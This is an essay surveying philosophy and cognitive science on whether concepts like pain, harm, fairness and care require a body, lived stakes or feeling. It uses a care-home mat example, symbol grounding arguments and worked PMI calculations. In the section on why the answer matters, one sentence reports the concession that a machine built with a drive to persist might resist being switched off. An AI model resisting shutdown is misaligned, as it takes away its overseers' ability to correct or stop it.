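# Whether human-like concepts of pain, harm, fairness and care require a body

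## The claim and what it would mean for it to be true

Philosophers, neuroscientists and AI researchers disagree about whether a mind needs a body to have concepts such as pain, harm, fairness and care. Applying one of these value concepts means judging that something is good or bad for someone. Humans learn them while growing up in bodies that hurt, tire and depend on other people. Computer programs now use the same words fluently without having grown up this way, and the disagreement is over what, if anything, they lack as a result.

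Suppose a care home wants to stop a resident with dementia, who can no longer speak, from getting up at night. A night worker lays a thin mat beside her bed, and its fibres make her bare soles itch. The mat leaves no mark, she can step off it whenever she likes, and after a few nights she stays in bed. A nurse, a language model and a robot with orders to put the mat down every evening must each decide whether it harms her. The nurse knows what an itch is like. The language model, a program trained on an enormous amount of text to predict the next word, has never itched, but its training text included many descriptions of itching, restraint and bad care homes. The robot can see the mat, grip it and measure its roughness, but it will never feel an itch.

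All three may well give the same answer. The claim is that only a being with a body and lived stakes will keep judging such cases as humans do when the cases get stranger. A being has lived stakes if events can go well or badly for it because it can be injured, go without what it needs, or die.

*The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* (Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues, 2025) gives one of the fullest statements of the claim. An organism is part of the world it acts on, so the world can damage the senses and limbs it acts with. Without effort, it also drifts towards states from which it cannot recover. It therefore has to keep its options open over a long time, which requires a grasp of cause and effect that holds across settings. Other creatures can widen its options or close them off, so their condition starts to matter to it too. On this account, the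 ability to cope with new situations and the disposition to care both arise from vulnerability and mortality. The step from needing others to caring about them is the least secure. A creature that helps others because they are useful to it has a reason to stop when they are not. Christov-Moore and colleagues reply that cooperation usually benefits the creature over a long enough time, and that the boundary of the self can expand to include reliable partners.

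### A weak form and a strong form

The idea belongs to a wider research programme on embodied cognition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Embodied cognition* (2011) defines cognition as embodied when parts of the body beyond the brain play a significant causal or constitutive role in it. These two roles are very different. A teacher is a cause of a pupil's knowledge of French, but is not part of that knowledge, and another teacher or a book could have taught the pupil instead. Flour is a constituent of bread because it is part of the bread itself.

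The weak form of the claim is that having a body helps people learn value concepts. Hardly anyone would deny this, since children learn about pain by falling over, for example. The strong form is that no mind can have these concepts without a body. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Embodied Cognition* reports a common objection to embodied cognition, that its supporters describe the body as constitutive of cognition when its role is merely causal. It is easy to make the same mistake here by treating evidence that a body helps people learn value concepts as evidence that having those concepts requires one.

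Even the weak form needs more evidence than activity in brain areas that control the body. The cognitive scientist Trott, in *Humans, LLMs, and the symbol grounding problem (pt. 1)*, reviews experiments in which reading words like "kick" activates brain areas that control the legs. This activity might contribute to understanding, or it might only accompany it. If the activity is necessary for understanding in people, Trott thinks language models probably lack something critical. That still wouldn't establish the strong form, because a machine might reach the same understanding in another way.

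In *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*, Chalmers (2024) notes that Aristotle and Aquinas held that human thought depends on the senses, yet allowed that angels could think without any. Chalmers argues that a "pure thinker", a being that has never sensed anything, is possible. It could do arithmetic, think about its own existence and form hypotheses about what causes its thoughts. But it could not fully possess the concept "painful", much like Mary, the scientist in a well-known thought experiment who learns everything about colour from inside a black-and-white room. If the pure thinker had language, it could use the word "painful" competently by relying on speakers who know the feeling, but its grasp of the concept would remain partial.

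So there is a respectable argument for the strong form in the case of pain, provided that "having" the concept means having all of it. The argument does not automatically apply to fairness, much of which concerns shares, turns and promises. It also leaves open how much of the concept of pain a mind needs to judge the itching mat correctly.

Véliz (2021) goes further in *Moral zombies*. She argues that nobody who lacks first-hand experience of pain can understand what it means to inflict it, and that a being without that understanding cannot act for moral reasons. She therefore requires sentience, the capacity to feel pleasure and pain. She requires a body only indirectly, because she thinks sentience may depend on having one, perhaps a biological one. A bodiless being that could somehow suffer would meet her condition, while a robot that could not suffer would fail it, however capable its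 body.

### Two ways of having a body

*Embodiment in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Kadambi, Aziz-Zadeh and colleagues, 2025) divides embodiment into two kinds. External embodiment is interaction with the surrounding world through sensing and action. Internal embodiment is the continuous monitoring and control of the system's own internal state. In animals, this means sensing hunger, temperature or damage and keeping them within the narrow limits the animal needs to survive.

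Most engineering effort has gone into the external kind. A multimodal model, such as GPT-5 or Gemini 2.5 Pro (both released in 2025), is a language model with added components that convert images, sound or video into a form it can process alongside text. If it is connected to motors, it can also move a robot's arm. Many researchers expect this to deal with the symbol grounding problem, the puzzle of how symbols can be about anything if only other symbols define them. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) accepts that a robot body could in principle do so, but doubts that it could stand in for feelings. Apart from a few specialised sensors, a robot like the one with the mat consists of hard, inert material that does not respond to heat, flow or chemistry as living tissue does.

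Kadambi and colleagues hold that models need internal embodiment to reach human-level generalization and to behave well towards others, but the failures they report are mostly failures of vision. People recognise a human body at once from a dozen dots marking its joints, but Gemini 2.0 identified the dots as a constellation. Later versions did better until the researchers rotated the picture by 20 degrees. Kadambi and colleagues expect more training and better architectures to reduce these failures, so the failures lend little support to the idea that models are missing hunger or its equivalent.

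A system can also have internal embodiment without lived stakes. A phone tracks its battery and temperature and slows down when it overheats, yet few people would say that things go badly for the phone. Christov-Moore and colleagues, however, define their conditions so abstractly that a program in a simulated world can meet them if its simulated senses wear out and it can reach a state that permanently ends its activity. Read their way, "no mind without a body" would not exclude software.

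### Knowing, extending and being moved

A body might be necessary for one of three abilities and irrelevant to another. Here, knowing a concept means being able to describe it and recognise familiar cases. Extending it means applying it correctly to unfamiliar cases. Being moved by it means acting on it, for example by taking the mat away because one sees that it harms the resident.

Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, found that language models can define a concept correctly without reliably applying it. They asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias, and 94.2% of the definitions were right. When the models had defined a concept correctly, they still misjudged a little over a quarter of the examples when asked whether something was an instance of it, where random guessing would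 misjudge half. They failed on 40% of the questions that asked them to produce or edit an example. GPT-4o, for instance, explained an ABAB rhyme scheme perfectly and then supplied a word that did not rhyme. Newer models have replaced all seven, so the rates are out of date, but the gap shows that a correct definition, which is good evidence of understanding in a person, can be poor evidence in a machine. The gap is not specific evidence that understanding requires a body, because the models also made mistakes with game theory concepts such as dominant strategies, which people can recognise without ever having felt hunger.

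A person can extend a concept to new cases without being moved by it. A torturer who invents a new torment correctly applies the concept of pain to a case nobody has met before, but has no inclination to spare the victim. Psychopaths are the real-life example. Véliz writes that they can report what other people consider right and wrong but feel no conviction about it themselves. They also have bodies and can die, so neither having a body nor having something to lose is enough to produce care.

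Examples of the motive without the concept have to come from much simpler systems. Christov-Moore and colleagues describe a simulated agent whose only goal is to keep as many options open as possible. When its designers made it represent a "pet" sharing its world, it gave up some of its own freedom of movement to increase the pet's, although they had given it no goal of helping. The agent could not have said what help is or recognised it anywhere else.

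Because the three abilities are separable, a finding about one may not apply to the others. People born unable to feel pain can show whether someone can know and extend the concept without the sensation, although they still have the rest of their bodies and can suffer in other ways. Experiments that alter bodily feeling with drugs or devices can show that feeling influences a judgment as someone makes it, but the person could have the concept with or without that influence. Comparing a model's ratings of words with people's ratings mostly tests knowing. An internal pattern that tracks pain might reflect only knowing and have no effect on what the model does. The behavior of robots and other agents is harder to interpret, because a robot that lays the mat may have failed to recognize the harm, or recognized it and continued anyway. Studies of simulated creatures with bodily needs provide evidence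 almost entirely about being moved.

### Why the answer matters

Language models learn about human values mostly from what people have written about situations they have met. Developers want those values to hold in new situations too. If a model's concept of harm matches the human one only in familiar situations, its good behaviour there can't be used to predict how it will behave in others.

Rane, Bruna and colleagues (2024) argue in *Concept Alignment* that shared values presuppose shared concepts. A young child who watches someone pour the same amount of juice into a short, wide glass and a tall, thin one will think the tall glass has more juice. The child and an adult may both want to divide the juice fairly but disagree about which division is fair, because the child does not yet have the concept of volume. People and machines can also use the same word for different concepts. One image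 classifier seemed to use the label "wolf" as people do, but researchers found that it was responding to the snow in the background.

An earlier paper puts a price on the mismatch. Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment*, consider a machine that infers what people want by watching what they do. Someone stands in a bicycle lane without knowing what it is. A machine that assumes she does know will conclude that she wants a bicycle to hit her. The paper compares an observer that allows for the person's own picture of the task with one that does not, and derives a limit on how far apart their performance can be:

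γ · Rmax / (1 − γ)² × (mismatch between the real task and the person's picture of it)

Here Rmax is the largest reward in the task, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much future rewards count. The mismatch is multiplied by at most 90 times Rmax at γ = 0.9 and at most 9,900 times Rmax at γ = 0.99, so a small conceptual error can become a large error about values when future rewards count heavily.

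The same thing happened with a simulated walker. It preferred a pink goal to a yellow one, but reached the pink goal in only one of three mazes because it did not know that some walls had gaps. The observer that ignored this lack of knowledge confidently and wrongly inferred a preference for yellow, while the one that allowed for it inferred the preference correctly, as 100 people who watched the same routes generally did.

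None of this shows that shared concepts require a body. The walker lacked a fact about walls, and a machine can learn to allow for that fact without feeling anything. Rane and colleagues hold that language is insufficient for shared concepts, but they mainly favour training on images, sound and robot experience, which is external embodiment. If lived stakes are also necessary, the remedy is far more drastic, since someone would have to build machines that can be harmed. Christov-Moore and colleagues concede that a machine with a drive to persist might resist being switched off.

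The answer also affects whether an emulated human brain, a computer simulation detailed enough to reproduce a particular person's mind, would carry human values more safely than a system trained on text. Chalmers distinguishes the thesis that thought requires having once been able to sense from the thesis that it requires being able to sense now. If the same distinction holds for value concepts, an emulation of an adult would meet the first requirement as soon as it started running, but might not meet the second unless someone also simulated a body for it.

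## Whether words learned only from other words can have meaning

The language model that judges the itching mat learned the word "itch" from sentences. Those sentences explain itching with words such as "skin", "scratch" and "rash", which the model also learned from sentences. If none of its words connects to anything outside the text, the model may only be producing the words that usually follow such a question, rather than judging the mat.

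### Harnad's dictionary

In *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), the psychologist Stevan Harnad asked readers to imagine learning Chinese from a dictionary that explains Chinese words in Chinese. Every definition leads the learner only to more characters. Someone who already speaks another language might eventually work out what the words mean, as people who decipher ancient scripts do, because she knows what writers are likely to write about. But someone with no first language has nothing to start from. Harnad thought the symbol-processing programs of the time were like this second learner, because they rearranged symbols by rules that depended only on the symbols' shapes, and their output had meaning only for the people who read it.

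Every definition in a dictionary, however large, contains words that themselves need defining, so some words must get their meaning in another way. Harnad proposes that they get it from the senses. A creature that sees horses forms internal copies of the shapes they cast on its retina, and it can tell one horse from another by comparing the copies. But the shapes of horses shade into those of mules and donkeys, so to recognise something as a horse, the creature must also learn, with feedback on its mistakes, which features reliably separate horses from the things it might confuse with them. The word "horse" then becomes the name of whatever has those features.

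The creature can build other words from words connected in this way. Someone who has never seen a zebra can pick one out at first sight if she can recognise horses and stripes and has heard that a zebra is a horse with stripes. The word "zebra" is then connected to the world through the words in its definition.

Few words need a direct connection to the things they refer to. Harnad's *Language writ large* (2025) describes work that treats a dictionary as a network, with each defining word linked to the word it defines. The smallest set of words from which all the others can be learned by definition alone contains about 1,000. Many different sets of that size would do, so the result does not show that people have to learn "pain" directly. Harnad's scheme seems to allow a learner to build "pain" from words such as "injury", "cry" and "avoid", just as "zebra" can be built from other words.

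Language models have not changed Harnad's mind. *Language writ large*, which takes the form of a conversation with GPT-4, includes the argument that such a model lacks even the indirect connection that "zebra" has, because none of the words in its definitions connects to anything. The model can still explain a new word to a person, who understands the explanation because she has seen and handled the things it mentions, but a printed dictionary can do the same without understanding anything. In a later comment, *Category Learning, Turing Testing, LLMs & Symbol Grounding*, Harnad calls the models' fluency cheating with a superhuman set of crib notes. In his view, only a robot that could do whatever people do with the things their words name would have words with a meaning of their own. *Will multimodal large language models ever achieve deep understanding of the world?* (2025) also describes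 text-only models as completely ungrounded, and assumes that adding other kinds of input has so far produced only shallow understanding.

Harnad argues for external embodiment. He treats feeling as a separate problem and admits that he cannot explain why a robot with every human ability would also need feelings. Even if he is right about language models, his argument does not support the idea that a mind needs lived stakes.

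### The octopus on the cable

In *Climbing towards NLU*, Bender and Koller (2020) argue that a machine trained only on text cannot learn what words mean. They imagine two English speakers, stranded on separate islands, who send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it finds patterns well enough to predict one castaway's replies to the other. One day it cuts the cable and starts replying in that castaway's place. It can manage small talk. But when the other castaway sends instructions for a coconut catapult and asks how to improve it, the octopus doesn't know what coconuts or ropes are, so it replies, "Cool idea, great job!" When a bear later chases her and she asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks, the octopus can't give her any useful advice.

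Bender and Koller define meaning as the relation between an expression and what a speaker intends to convey by it, which is normally about something outside language. Text contains only the expressions, so a system that learns from text alone has no access to what speakers intend to convey, however much text it is given.

Bender and Koller also predict that the octopus will sooner or later give itself away. When they described the bear and the sticks to GPT-2, a language model from 2019, it answered, "You're not going to get away with this!" Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) point out in *The Vector Grounding Problem* that newer models often give plausible answers to questions like the one about the catapult. They therefore imagine an octopus that the castaways never find out. Its messages might still be meaningless to it, but it would make no mistake that revealed this.

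Bender and Koller would not have to change their view. They discuss programs that learn to translate between two languages without seeing any translated sentences. They write that if these programs became as accurate as ordinary ones, the lesson might be that accurate translation does not require understanding. This position is consistent, but it means that success at a task cannot count as evidence of meaning. Their claim also covers only systems that learn purely by predicting text, and they accept that a system could learn some meaning from text combined with images or other evidence of what people intend. Developers now train most chatbots on people's ratings of their answers, and many on images as well. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the field, reports that in 2022 about half of language researchers agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language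 in some non-trivial sense.

### What counting words can capture

The octopus notices that certain words turn up in similar company. Distributional semantics makes a method of this by representing a word's meaning through the contexts in which people use it. The simplest version starts with counting how often pairs of words occur near each other, for example within five words. Suppose a small collection of text gives these invented counts:

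| | the | throbbing | relieve | wooden | total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **pain** | 100 | 24 | 36 | 0 | 160 |
| **ache** | 50 | 16 | 14 | 0 | 80 |
| **table** | 100 | 0 | 0 | 60 | 160 |
| **total** | 250 | 40 | 50 | 60 | 400 |

The largest numbers are the least informative, because "the" appears near almost every noun. Pointwise mutual information (PMI) corrects for this. It compares how often two words occur together with how often they would do so if they had nothing to do with each other:

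PMI(w, c) = log₂ [ P(w, c) / (P(w) × P(c)) ]

Here P(w, c) is the share of all 400 pairs that consist of word w and context word c, while P(w) and P(c) are the shares that contain each of them. "Pain" and "relieve" make up 36/400 = 0.09 of the pairs. If they were unrelated, the expected share would be 160/400 × 50/400 = 0.05. The pair is 1.8 times as common as that, and log₂ 1.8 is about 0.85. "Pain" and "the" occur together exactly as often as chance predicts, so their PMI is 0. The logarithm of 0 is minus infinity, which would make pairs that never occur impossible to work with, so researchers usually replace all negative values with 0:

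| | the | throbbing | relieve | wooden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **pain** | 0 | 0.58 | 0.85 | 0 |
| **ache** | 0 | 1.00 | 0.49 | 0 |
| **table** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.32 |

Each row is now a vector, a list of numbers that one can picture as an arrow. Cosine similarity measures how closely two arrows point in the same direction:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| × |v|)

The top line is the sum of the products of the matching entries, and the bottom line is the product of the two arrows' lengths. For "pain" and "ache" this gives (0.58 × 1.00 + 0.85 × 0.49) / (1.03 × 1.11), or about 0.87, where 1 would mean the same direction. "Pain" and "table" have no context in common once "the" has dropped out, so their similarity is 0. With the raw counts it would have been 0.79, because both words follow "the".

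Someone who could not read English could do this calculation, and the similarities would stay the same if she replaced each word with its own random string. Harnad's complaint therefore applies in full. The method also tends to give opposites similar vectors. People write both "painful" and "painless" about injections and visits to the dentist, so the two words can have very similar vectors even though the difference between them matters to patients.

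A language model also represents words as vectors, but it learns them by predicting text instead of counting words. Training starts from arbitrary numbers. The model repeatedly predicts the next word of a text, and an algorithm adjusts the numbers slightly each time to make the correct word more likely. The table above has a single row for "pain", whereas a language model computes a new vector each time the word occurs, based on the words before it. "Pain" therefore gets one vector in "her knee throbbed with pain" and another in "my little brother is a pain". Good predictions also depend on who did what to whom, which a table of word pairs leaves out. For these reasons, the vectors are much more informative than counts, but a text-only model still has no source of information besides text.

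### Meaning as a role among other concepts

Piantadosi and Hill (2022) argue in *Meaning without reference in large language models* that words learned only from other words may have a good deal of meaning, because a concept gets its meaning mainly from how it relates to other concepts. A country could issue postage stamps made of clear glass or larger than a house, and they would still be stamps if people paid for them and put them on things to have them delivered. The concept's relations to paying, letters and delivery matter more than any stamp a person has seen. The word "justice" also has a meaning, though there is no object one could point to as its referent.

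On this view, the octopus has some parts of the role of "coconut" but lacks others, such as what coconuts look like. People are often in a similar position. They talked sensibly about water for thousands of years without knowing it was H₂O.

Piantadosi and Hill think a model can recover these roles from text because people's concepts shaped what they wrote. They compare this to a mathematical result about systems with several changing quantities, where a record of just one quantity over time is sometimes enough to reconstruct the geometry of the whole system. Text might be a similarly partial record of human thought. The comparison does not prove that text contains enough information, but it is a good reason not to dismiss the possibility as obviously false.

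Coelho Mollo and Millière object that many different networks of concepts can be consistent, and that relations inside a network do not determine which part of the world it describes. In a language with only two sentences, "people avoid pain" and "people seek pleasure", swapping "pain" with "pleasure" and "avoid" with "seek" gives back the same two sentences. Nothing in the language determines which word names the unpleasant feeling. English has vastly more sentences and far fewer symmetries of this kind, so the swap would not give back the same sentences about burns and broken bones. But those sentences are also made of words, so the objection applies to them too.

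Piantadosi and Hill count reference as one part of a concept's role, important for some concepts and not for others. They say the same of colour and of valence (pleasantness or unpleasantness). Their theory therefore works better for fairness than for pain. A model can learn from text that people find pain unpleasant. In a person, the thought "this hurts" is also connected to pulling the hand away and wanting the feeling to stop, and a model does not acquire that connection just by learning a description of it. If language models lack this part of the role, the gap may have less effect on whether they can apply the concept than on whether it motivates them.

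### Meaning borrowed from other speakers

Most people understand some of their concepts incompletely and rely on other people to fill the gaps. Social externalism, which the philosophers Hilary Putnam and Tyler Burge developed in the 1970s, holds that what someone's concept is about depends partly on how their community uses the word. Burge describes a patient who fears that his arthritis has spread to his thigh. His doctor tells him that arthritis affects only the joints, and he accepts the correction. Accepting it makes sense only if he had been talking about arthritis all along and was wrong about it.

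A chatbot that advises patients could share the concept of a headache in the same way. Unlike Burge's patient, it has the textbook knowledge but has never had the ailment. Its designers built it to find out what is wrong with people, so it does its job well only if it correctly identifies who has a headache. It relies on what patients report, and it changes how it uses the word when someone who knows better corrects it. A program that only continues text has a weaker claim to the concept, because its success depends on which words come next and not on whether anyone has a headache. Still, *Agentic Large Language Models* reports a 2024 argument by Mandelkern and Linzen that models may inherit reference. People can refer to the Andromeda galaxy without ever having looked at it because their community has a history of using the name, and models learn from what that community has written.

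Some philosophers think pain is an exception because they believe in phenomenal concepts, which nobody can have without having had the relevant experience. Mary in her black-and-white room is a problem for this view, because she can correctly say that ripe tomatoes are red and seems to be talking about the same colour as everyone else. These philosophers can answer that Mary already has a public concept of red and acquires a private one when she first sees a tomato. By the same reasoning, a chatbot could have the public concept of pain, as Chalmers's pure thinker would if it had language.

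Relying on other people for a word's meaning also works best when someone else knows more and can correct mistakes, as a doctor can correct a patient about arthritis. The woman who has to step on the mat is best placed to correct a chatbot about it, but she can no longer speak.

### Meaning from a history of selection

Coelho Mollo and Millière think the word "grounding" has confused the debate because researchers use it for five different things. A word can connect to sensations and movements, to other words, to an understanding that two speakers share, to a store of facts, or to the thing it is about. They argue that only the last connection, which they call referential grounding, answers Harnad's question, because the others link one representation to another. They think Harnad's own solution has this flaw too, because an inner image of a horse is also a representation, and something still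 has to explain why it is about horses.

Their explanation draws on theories that philosophers developed for animals. On these theories, an internal state must meet two conditions to be about something. It must carry information about that thing, as smoke carries information about fire, and evolution, learning or training must have favoured it because it carried that information. The second condition explains why a representation can be mistaken when smoke cannot. For example, the function of cells in the visual cortex is to detect edges, because detecting edges helped animals in the past, so a cell that fires when there is no edge misrepresents what is there.

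Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that some language models meet both conditions. Text carries information about the world because people who live in the world wrote it. Models get this information indirectly, but most people also learned about enriched uranium indirectly, and they can still refer to it. Training on human ratings meets the second condition. If raters reward true answers, training favours internal states that help the model give true answers, and whether an answer is true depends on how the world is.

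Neither condition mentions a body. To show that rich sensory data would not be enough, Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine an implant that records everything millions of people see, hear and do from birth. A network that learned to predict these recordings would link "football" to the sight of a pitch and the movement of a kick, but like a language model, it would still only be predicting records of other beings' contact with the world. Connecting a language model to a robot is not enough either. In a 2022 system called SayCan, a language model breaks a request such as "bring me an apple" into steps for a robot to carry out, but the model learns nothing from whether the apple arrives. In a later post, also titled *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière see more promise in vision-language-action models, which learn to control a robot from images, language and records of movement.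 Training these models favours internal states that help the robot's actions succeed. But success for the robot in the care home might just mean that the mat ends up flat and in the right place, and training for that would not favour a state that carries information about itching.

The theory is more convincing for capital cities than for harm. Raters can look up the capital of Australia, but they have to use their own judgment about harm, so training could favour a state that tracks harm or one that tracks what raters call harmful. In cases the raters judge correctly, nobody could tell from the model's answers which state it has. In the post, Coelho Mollo and Millière raise the related possibility that a model's internal states might be about features of the world that do not match any human concept.

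Cojocariu (2023), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, argues that the theory works for frogs but fails for language models. Frogs' eyes became good at detecting flies because frogs that snapped at nothing went hungry. The frog that detects the fly is also the one that eats or starves. A language model's raters are in contact with the world, but training gives the model only their verdicts on pieces of text. A passing fly immediately activates the frog's cells. Fires that people once wrote about helped shape the model, but a fire burning now has no effect on it. Cojocariu imagines settlers taking a language model to Mars. Their use of "outside" soon changes because outside is now a place that kills them, but the model still recommends stepping outside for fresh air.

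The Mars example is weaker than it looks. Books about Mars describe its unbreathable air, so a model could give the right advice without new training, and the settlers could also tell it where they are. A person who had never heard of Mars might give the same bad advice, and her word "air" would still refer to air. Cojocariu's better argument is about the order in which children learn. A child meets dogs, then learns to say "dog" when one is there, and only later talks about dogs in general. Language models start with the general talk, and adding a camera would not give them the earlier steps, which are encounters that matter to the learner. This argument relies on something close to lived stakes, which Harnad's does not. But children's learning in this order does not show that no other order could work.

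Cojocariu also concludes that no test in language can distinguish real grounding from a sufficiently good command of language. If so, a system can lack grounding without making mistakes in what it says, and a lack of grounding alone is not a reason to expect a language model to misjudge new cases.

### Referring to pain and judging it correctly

Even if Coelho Mollo and Millière are right that a model's word "pain" refers to pain, the model could still apply the word badly, just as Burge's patient referred to arthritis when he wrongly thought he had it in his thigh. Into the 1980s, some doctors operated on newborn babies with little or no pain relief because they believed that babies could not feel pain as adults do. These doctors had bodies, had been hurt themselves and knew what the word "pain" referred to, but they were wrong about who could feel it.

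Even if Bender and Koller are right that the model's words mean nothing to it, an octopus that the castaways never detected would still give the right answer about the mat. Bender and Koller expect any real octopus to fail eventually, because people keep having new things to say. That is a prediction about extending concepts to new cases, and it does not follow from their definition of meaning. A care home deciding whether to rely on the model would need to know how often it misjudges unfamiliar cases, which a proof that its words refer to things would not show.

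## Why value concepts might need feeling and personal stakes

Even if a model's word "harm" refers to harm, the model might lack something people use to decide whether the itching mat harms the resident. Philosophers and scientists have suggested four candidates: the bodily experiences that shape moral ideas, the feelings that mark things as good or bad, having something of one's own to lose, and an insider's sense of what makes an act cruel or kind.

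### Moral ideas built from the body

The linguist George Lakoff and the philosopher Mark Johnson argue in *Philosophy in the Flesh* (1999) that people understand most abstract ideas by borrowing the structure of bodily ones. *What General Intelligence Requires* (Bakshi, 2026) gives some of their examples: people think of understanding as grasping, of time as movement through space, and of more as higher. Lakoff and Johnson find the same borrowing in moral language. People describe someone good as upright, as having backbone, and as keeping their balance when temptation pushes them. They say that a cheat plays dirty and has a stain on his record, that a victim can demand payback, and that punishment evens the score.

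As an argument about minds without bodies, this becomes:

1. People understand moral ideas largely through bodily experiences such as standing upright, losing their balance, being strong and getting dirty.
2. A mind that has never had these experiences lacks the material from which people build the ideas.
3. So a mind without a body cannot have the same moral ideas.

Much of Lakoff and Johnson's evidence consists of phrases that are common in a language model's training text. Someone who reads enough about dirty money and clean consciences can work out which words about dirt and cleaning also apply to wrongdoing. For example, people talk about laundering money but not about rinsing it. Someone who has used a wheelchair since birth can also call a colleague upright and mean what everyone else means.

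The images also provide little of what a person needs to judge whether something is wrong. Someone who knew only that wrongdoing is like dirt would have no reason to object to the mat, because it is clean and leaves no mark.

In *Perceptual Symbol Systems* (1999), the psychologist Lawrence Barsalou similarly objects that someone who knows only that anger is like hot liquid bursting out of a container lacks an adequate concept of anger. She also needs to know anger directly. He proposes that the brain keeps traces of whole situations, including what the person saw, did and felt, and partly re-enacts them when she thinks. For example, someone hears that there is a balloon above a cloud, imagines it, then looks up and finds that the sky matches what she imagined. On his account, her concept of truth comes from many such episodes. By the same reasoning, a concept of unfairness might include re-enacting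 the smaller slice of cake, the glance at a brother's plate and the resentment that followed.

This is a better argument than the one from metaphor, because it identifies something that text does not contain, the feeling of resentment, which a camera would not supply either. But the scene with the cake also includes public facts that affect whether the division was fair, such as who cut the slices, who had missed lunch and who had been promised the bigger piece, and stories describe such facts at length. Barsalou's theory therefore gives a reason to think that a model's concept of unfairness is incomplete, but much less reason to think that the missing part determines whether a new case is unfair.

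### Feeling as the source of value

The neuroscientist Antonio Damasio argues in *Descartes' Error* (1994) that feelings help people make decisions. When a choice turns out badly, the body reacts, perhaps with a tight stomach or a faster heartbeat. The brain learns to associate these reactions with that kind of choice and brings them back when a similar option comes up, so the person feels uneasy about the option before working out its consequences. Damasio calls these learned signals somatic markers, from the Greek word for body. His main evidence comes from patients with damage to the front of the brain, who can reason well but still make ruinous choices.

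Damasio also wrote a 2026 paper in *Neuron* with Kadambi and colleagues. They argue that AI models lack internal embodiment, and that signals from inside the body are a different kind of data from sights and sounds. On the theory they use, the brain constantly predicts its inputs. When it expects an empty street and sees a car, it revises the expectation. When it expects a body temperature of 37 degrees and the temperature drops, it keeps the expectation, because an animal that simply updated its beliefs about its temperature would die. Instead, it makes the body shiver until the temperature comes back up.

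The argument has four steps:

1. To judge things good or bad, a mind needs a source of value, and a neutral description of the facts does not provide one.
2. In animals, the source is the need to keep the body within the limits of survival, which people experience as feeling.
3. Current AI models have no internal states that they must keep within limits.
4. So their judgments of good and bad have no source of their own.

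The argument is much stronger as an explanation of why the nurse would bother to do anything about the mat than of how she judges that it is bad for the resident. Her own temperature and blood sugar have nothing to do with whether it is. She has to evaluate the resident's condition, and she could in principle do that with a concept of value she had learned from others. Similarly, if a model's judgments have no source of their own, they may be borrowed from others and can still be correct.

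Damasio's theory also makes the body less essential than it first appears. He thinks the brain can take a short cut, which he calls the "as-if" loop, by activating its own map of a bodily change without changing the body. This internal signal then guides the decision. The brain may have needed the body to learn the signal, but that makes the body only a cause of the signal, and some other process might produce a similar one in a machine.

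UCLA Health quotes Kadambi describing the human body as "a kind of built-in safety system" that registers when someone is uncertain, exhausted or in danger. But the body registers these things about its owner. An exhausted nurse at the end of a night shift has a strong bodily reason to sit down and leave the mat where it is. Kadambi and colleagues themselves cite simulated agents that had needs but helped each other only when their designers had coupled the agents' internal states.

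One proposal describes three kinds of test for future models. The first would require a model to keep simulated energy and temperature steady even when this interfered with its task. The second would check whether models share resources with a distressed partner, and the third whether they can monitor themselves. None of these tests compares how a model with internal states and an otherwise identical model without them handle unfamiliar cases of harm. Without that comparison, the claim that human-level generalization requires internal embodiment remains a hypothesis.

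### Having something to lose

In 1979, the philosopher John Haugeland wrote that "the trouble with artificial intelligence is that computers don't give a damn." He was trying to explain why the language programs of the time were so bad at understanding stories. According to *The Prospects for AI*, a set of Lancaster University course notes, he argued that some of what people say makes sense only to someone who knows how guilt, shame or embarrassment can make a person feel smaller. He described an embarrassing incident and argued that nobody could translate an account of it into German without understanding why it was embarrassing.

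1. Some events have the meaning they do because they damage or enhance someone's sense of who they are.
2. Only a being with a self that events can damage or enhance can understand this.
3. Computers have no such self.
4. So there are things people say that computers cannot understand.

Haugeland meant this argument to explain an observable failure. In the Eurozine interview *Intelligence and the ability to take responsibility*, he contrasts it with John Searle's thought experiment about a man who answers questions in Chinese by following rules for manipulating symbols he cannot read. Searle held that such a system would understand nothing even if it worked very well, whereas Haugeland was explaining why AI systems did not work. Language models now translate embarrassing stories well and can explain what is embarrassing about them, so that failure has largely disappeared. Either the models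 have a self that can be embarrassed, which few people believe, or the second premise is false for the kind of understanding that translation requires.

A defender can drop the prediction that a machine without care will make mistakes and still hold that understanding requires care. *Haugeland's understanding* (2025) treats care and the capacity to take responsibility as conditions that make understanding possible, and rejects theories on which a machine could understand first and have care added later. On this reading, even a perfect translation would not show that the translator understood the story. Like Bender and Koller's definition of meaning, this principle gives no reason to expect mistakes.

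One version of the argument does predict mistakes. A nurse who would be ashamed to have overlooked a resident's suffering has a reason to look again when something seems odd, including in situations nobody trained her for. Training penalises a model's wrong answers only while it lasts and only on the cases it contains. Stakes might therefore help people extend concepts to new cases by making them keep checking. But stakes also give people reasons to get things wrong. If the nurse approved the mat last week, shame gives her a motive to decide that it is harmless. Her judgment would improve if she cared about the resident, which having a great deal to lose does not guarantee.

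An essay in Epoché Magazine (2023) accepts Haugeland's diagnosis that computers don't give a damn, but treats this as a design problem. It suggests that computers might come to care if their makers gave them a better grasp of finitude, of time and of a complex world they must respond to. If so, caring would not require a living body.

### The outsider who cannot predict

The philosopher John McDowell made the argument that bears most directly on new cases. It concerns thick concepts, such as cruelty and tact, which both describe and evaluate, though he meant it to cover thin ones such as "good" and "wrong" too. In *Shapelessness in Context*, Väyrynen quotes the philosopher Margaret Little, who counts it as cruel to kick a dog, to tease someone who is easily hurt, or to leave a person off a party's guest list through forgetfulness. A doctor who pushes a needle into a patient's spine to draw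 off fluid causes more pain than any of these but is not cruel. It is hard to say what the cruel acts share and the doctor's act lacks without using "cruel" or a similar word.

McDowell imagines an outsider who watches a community apply such a word but has no grasp of why its members admire or condemn what they do. Combining his argument with the further step that links it to feeling gives:

1. If a neutral description picked out exactly the acts that insiders call cruel, an outsider could learn it and predict what they would call cruel next, without understanding what they have against cruelty.
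2. No outsider could do this.
3. So no neutral description picks out exactly those acts.
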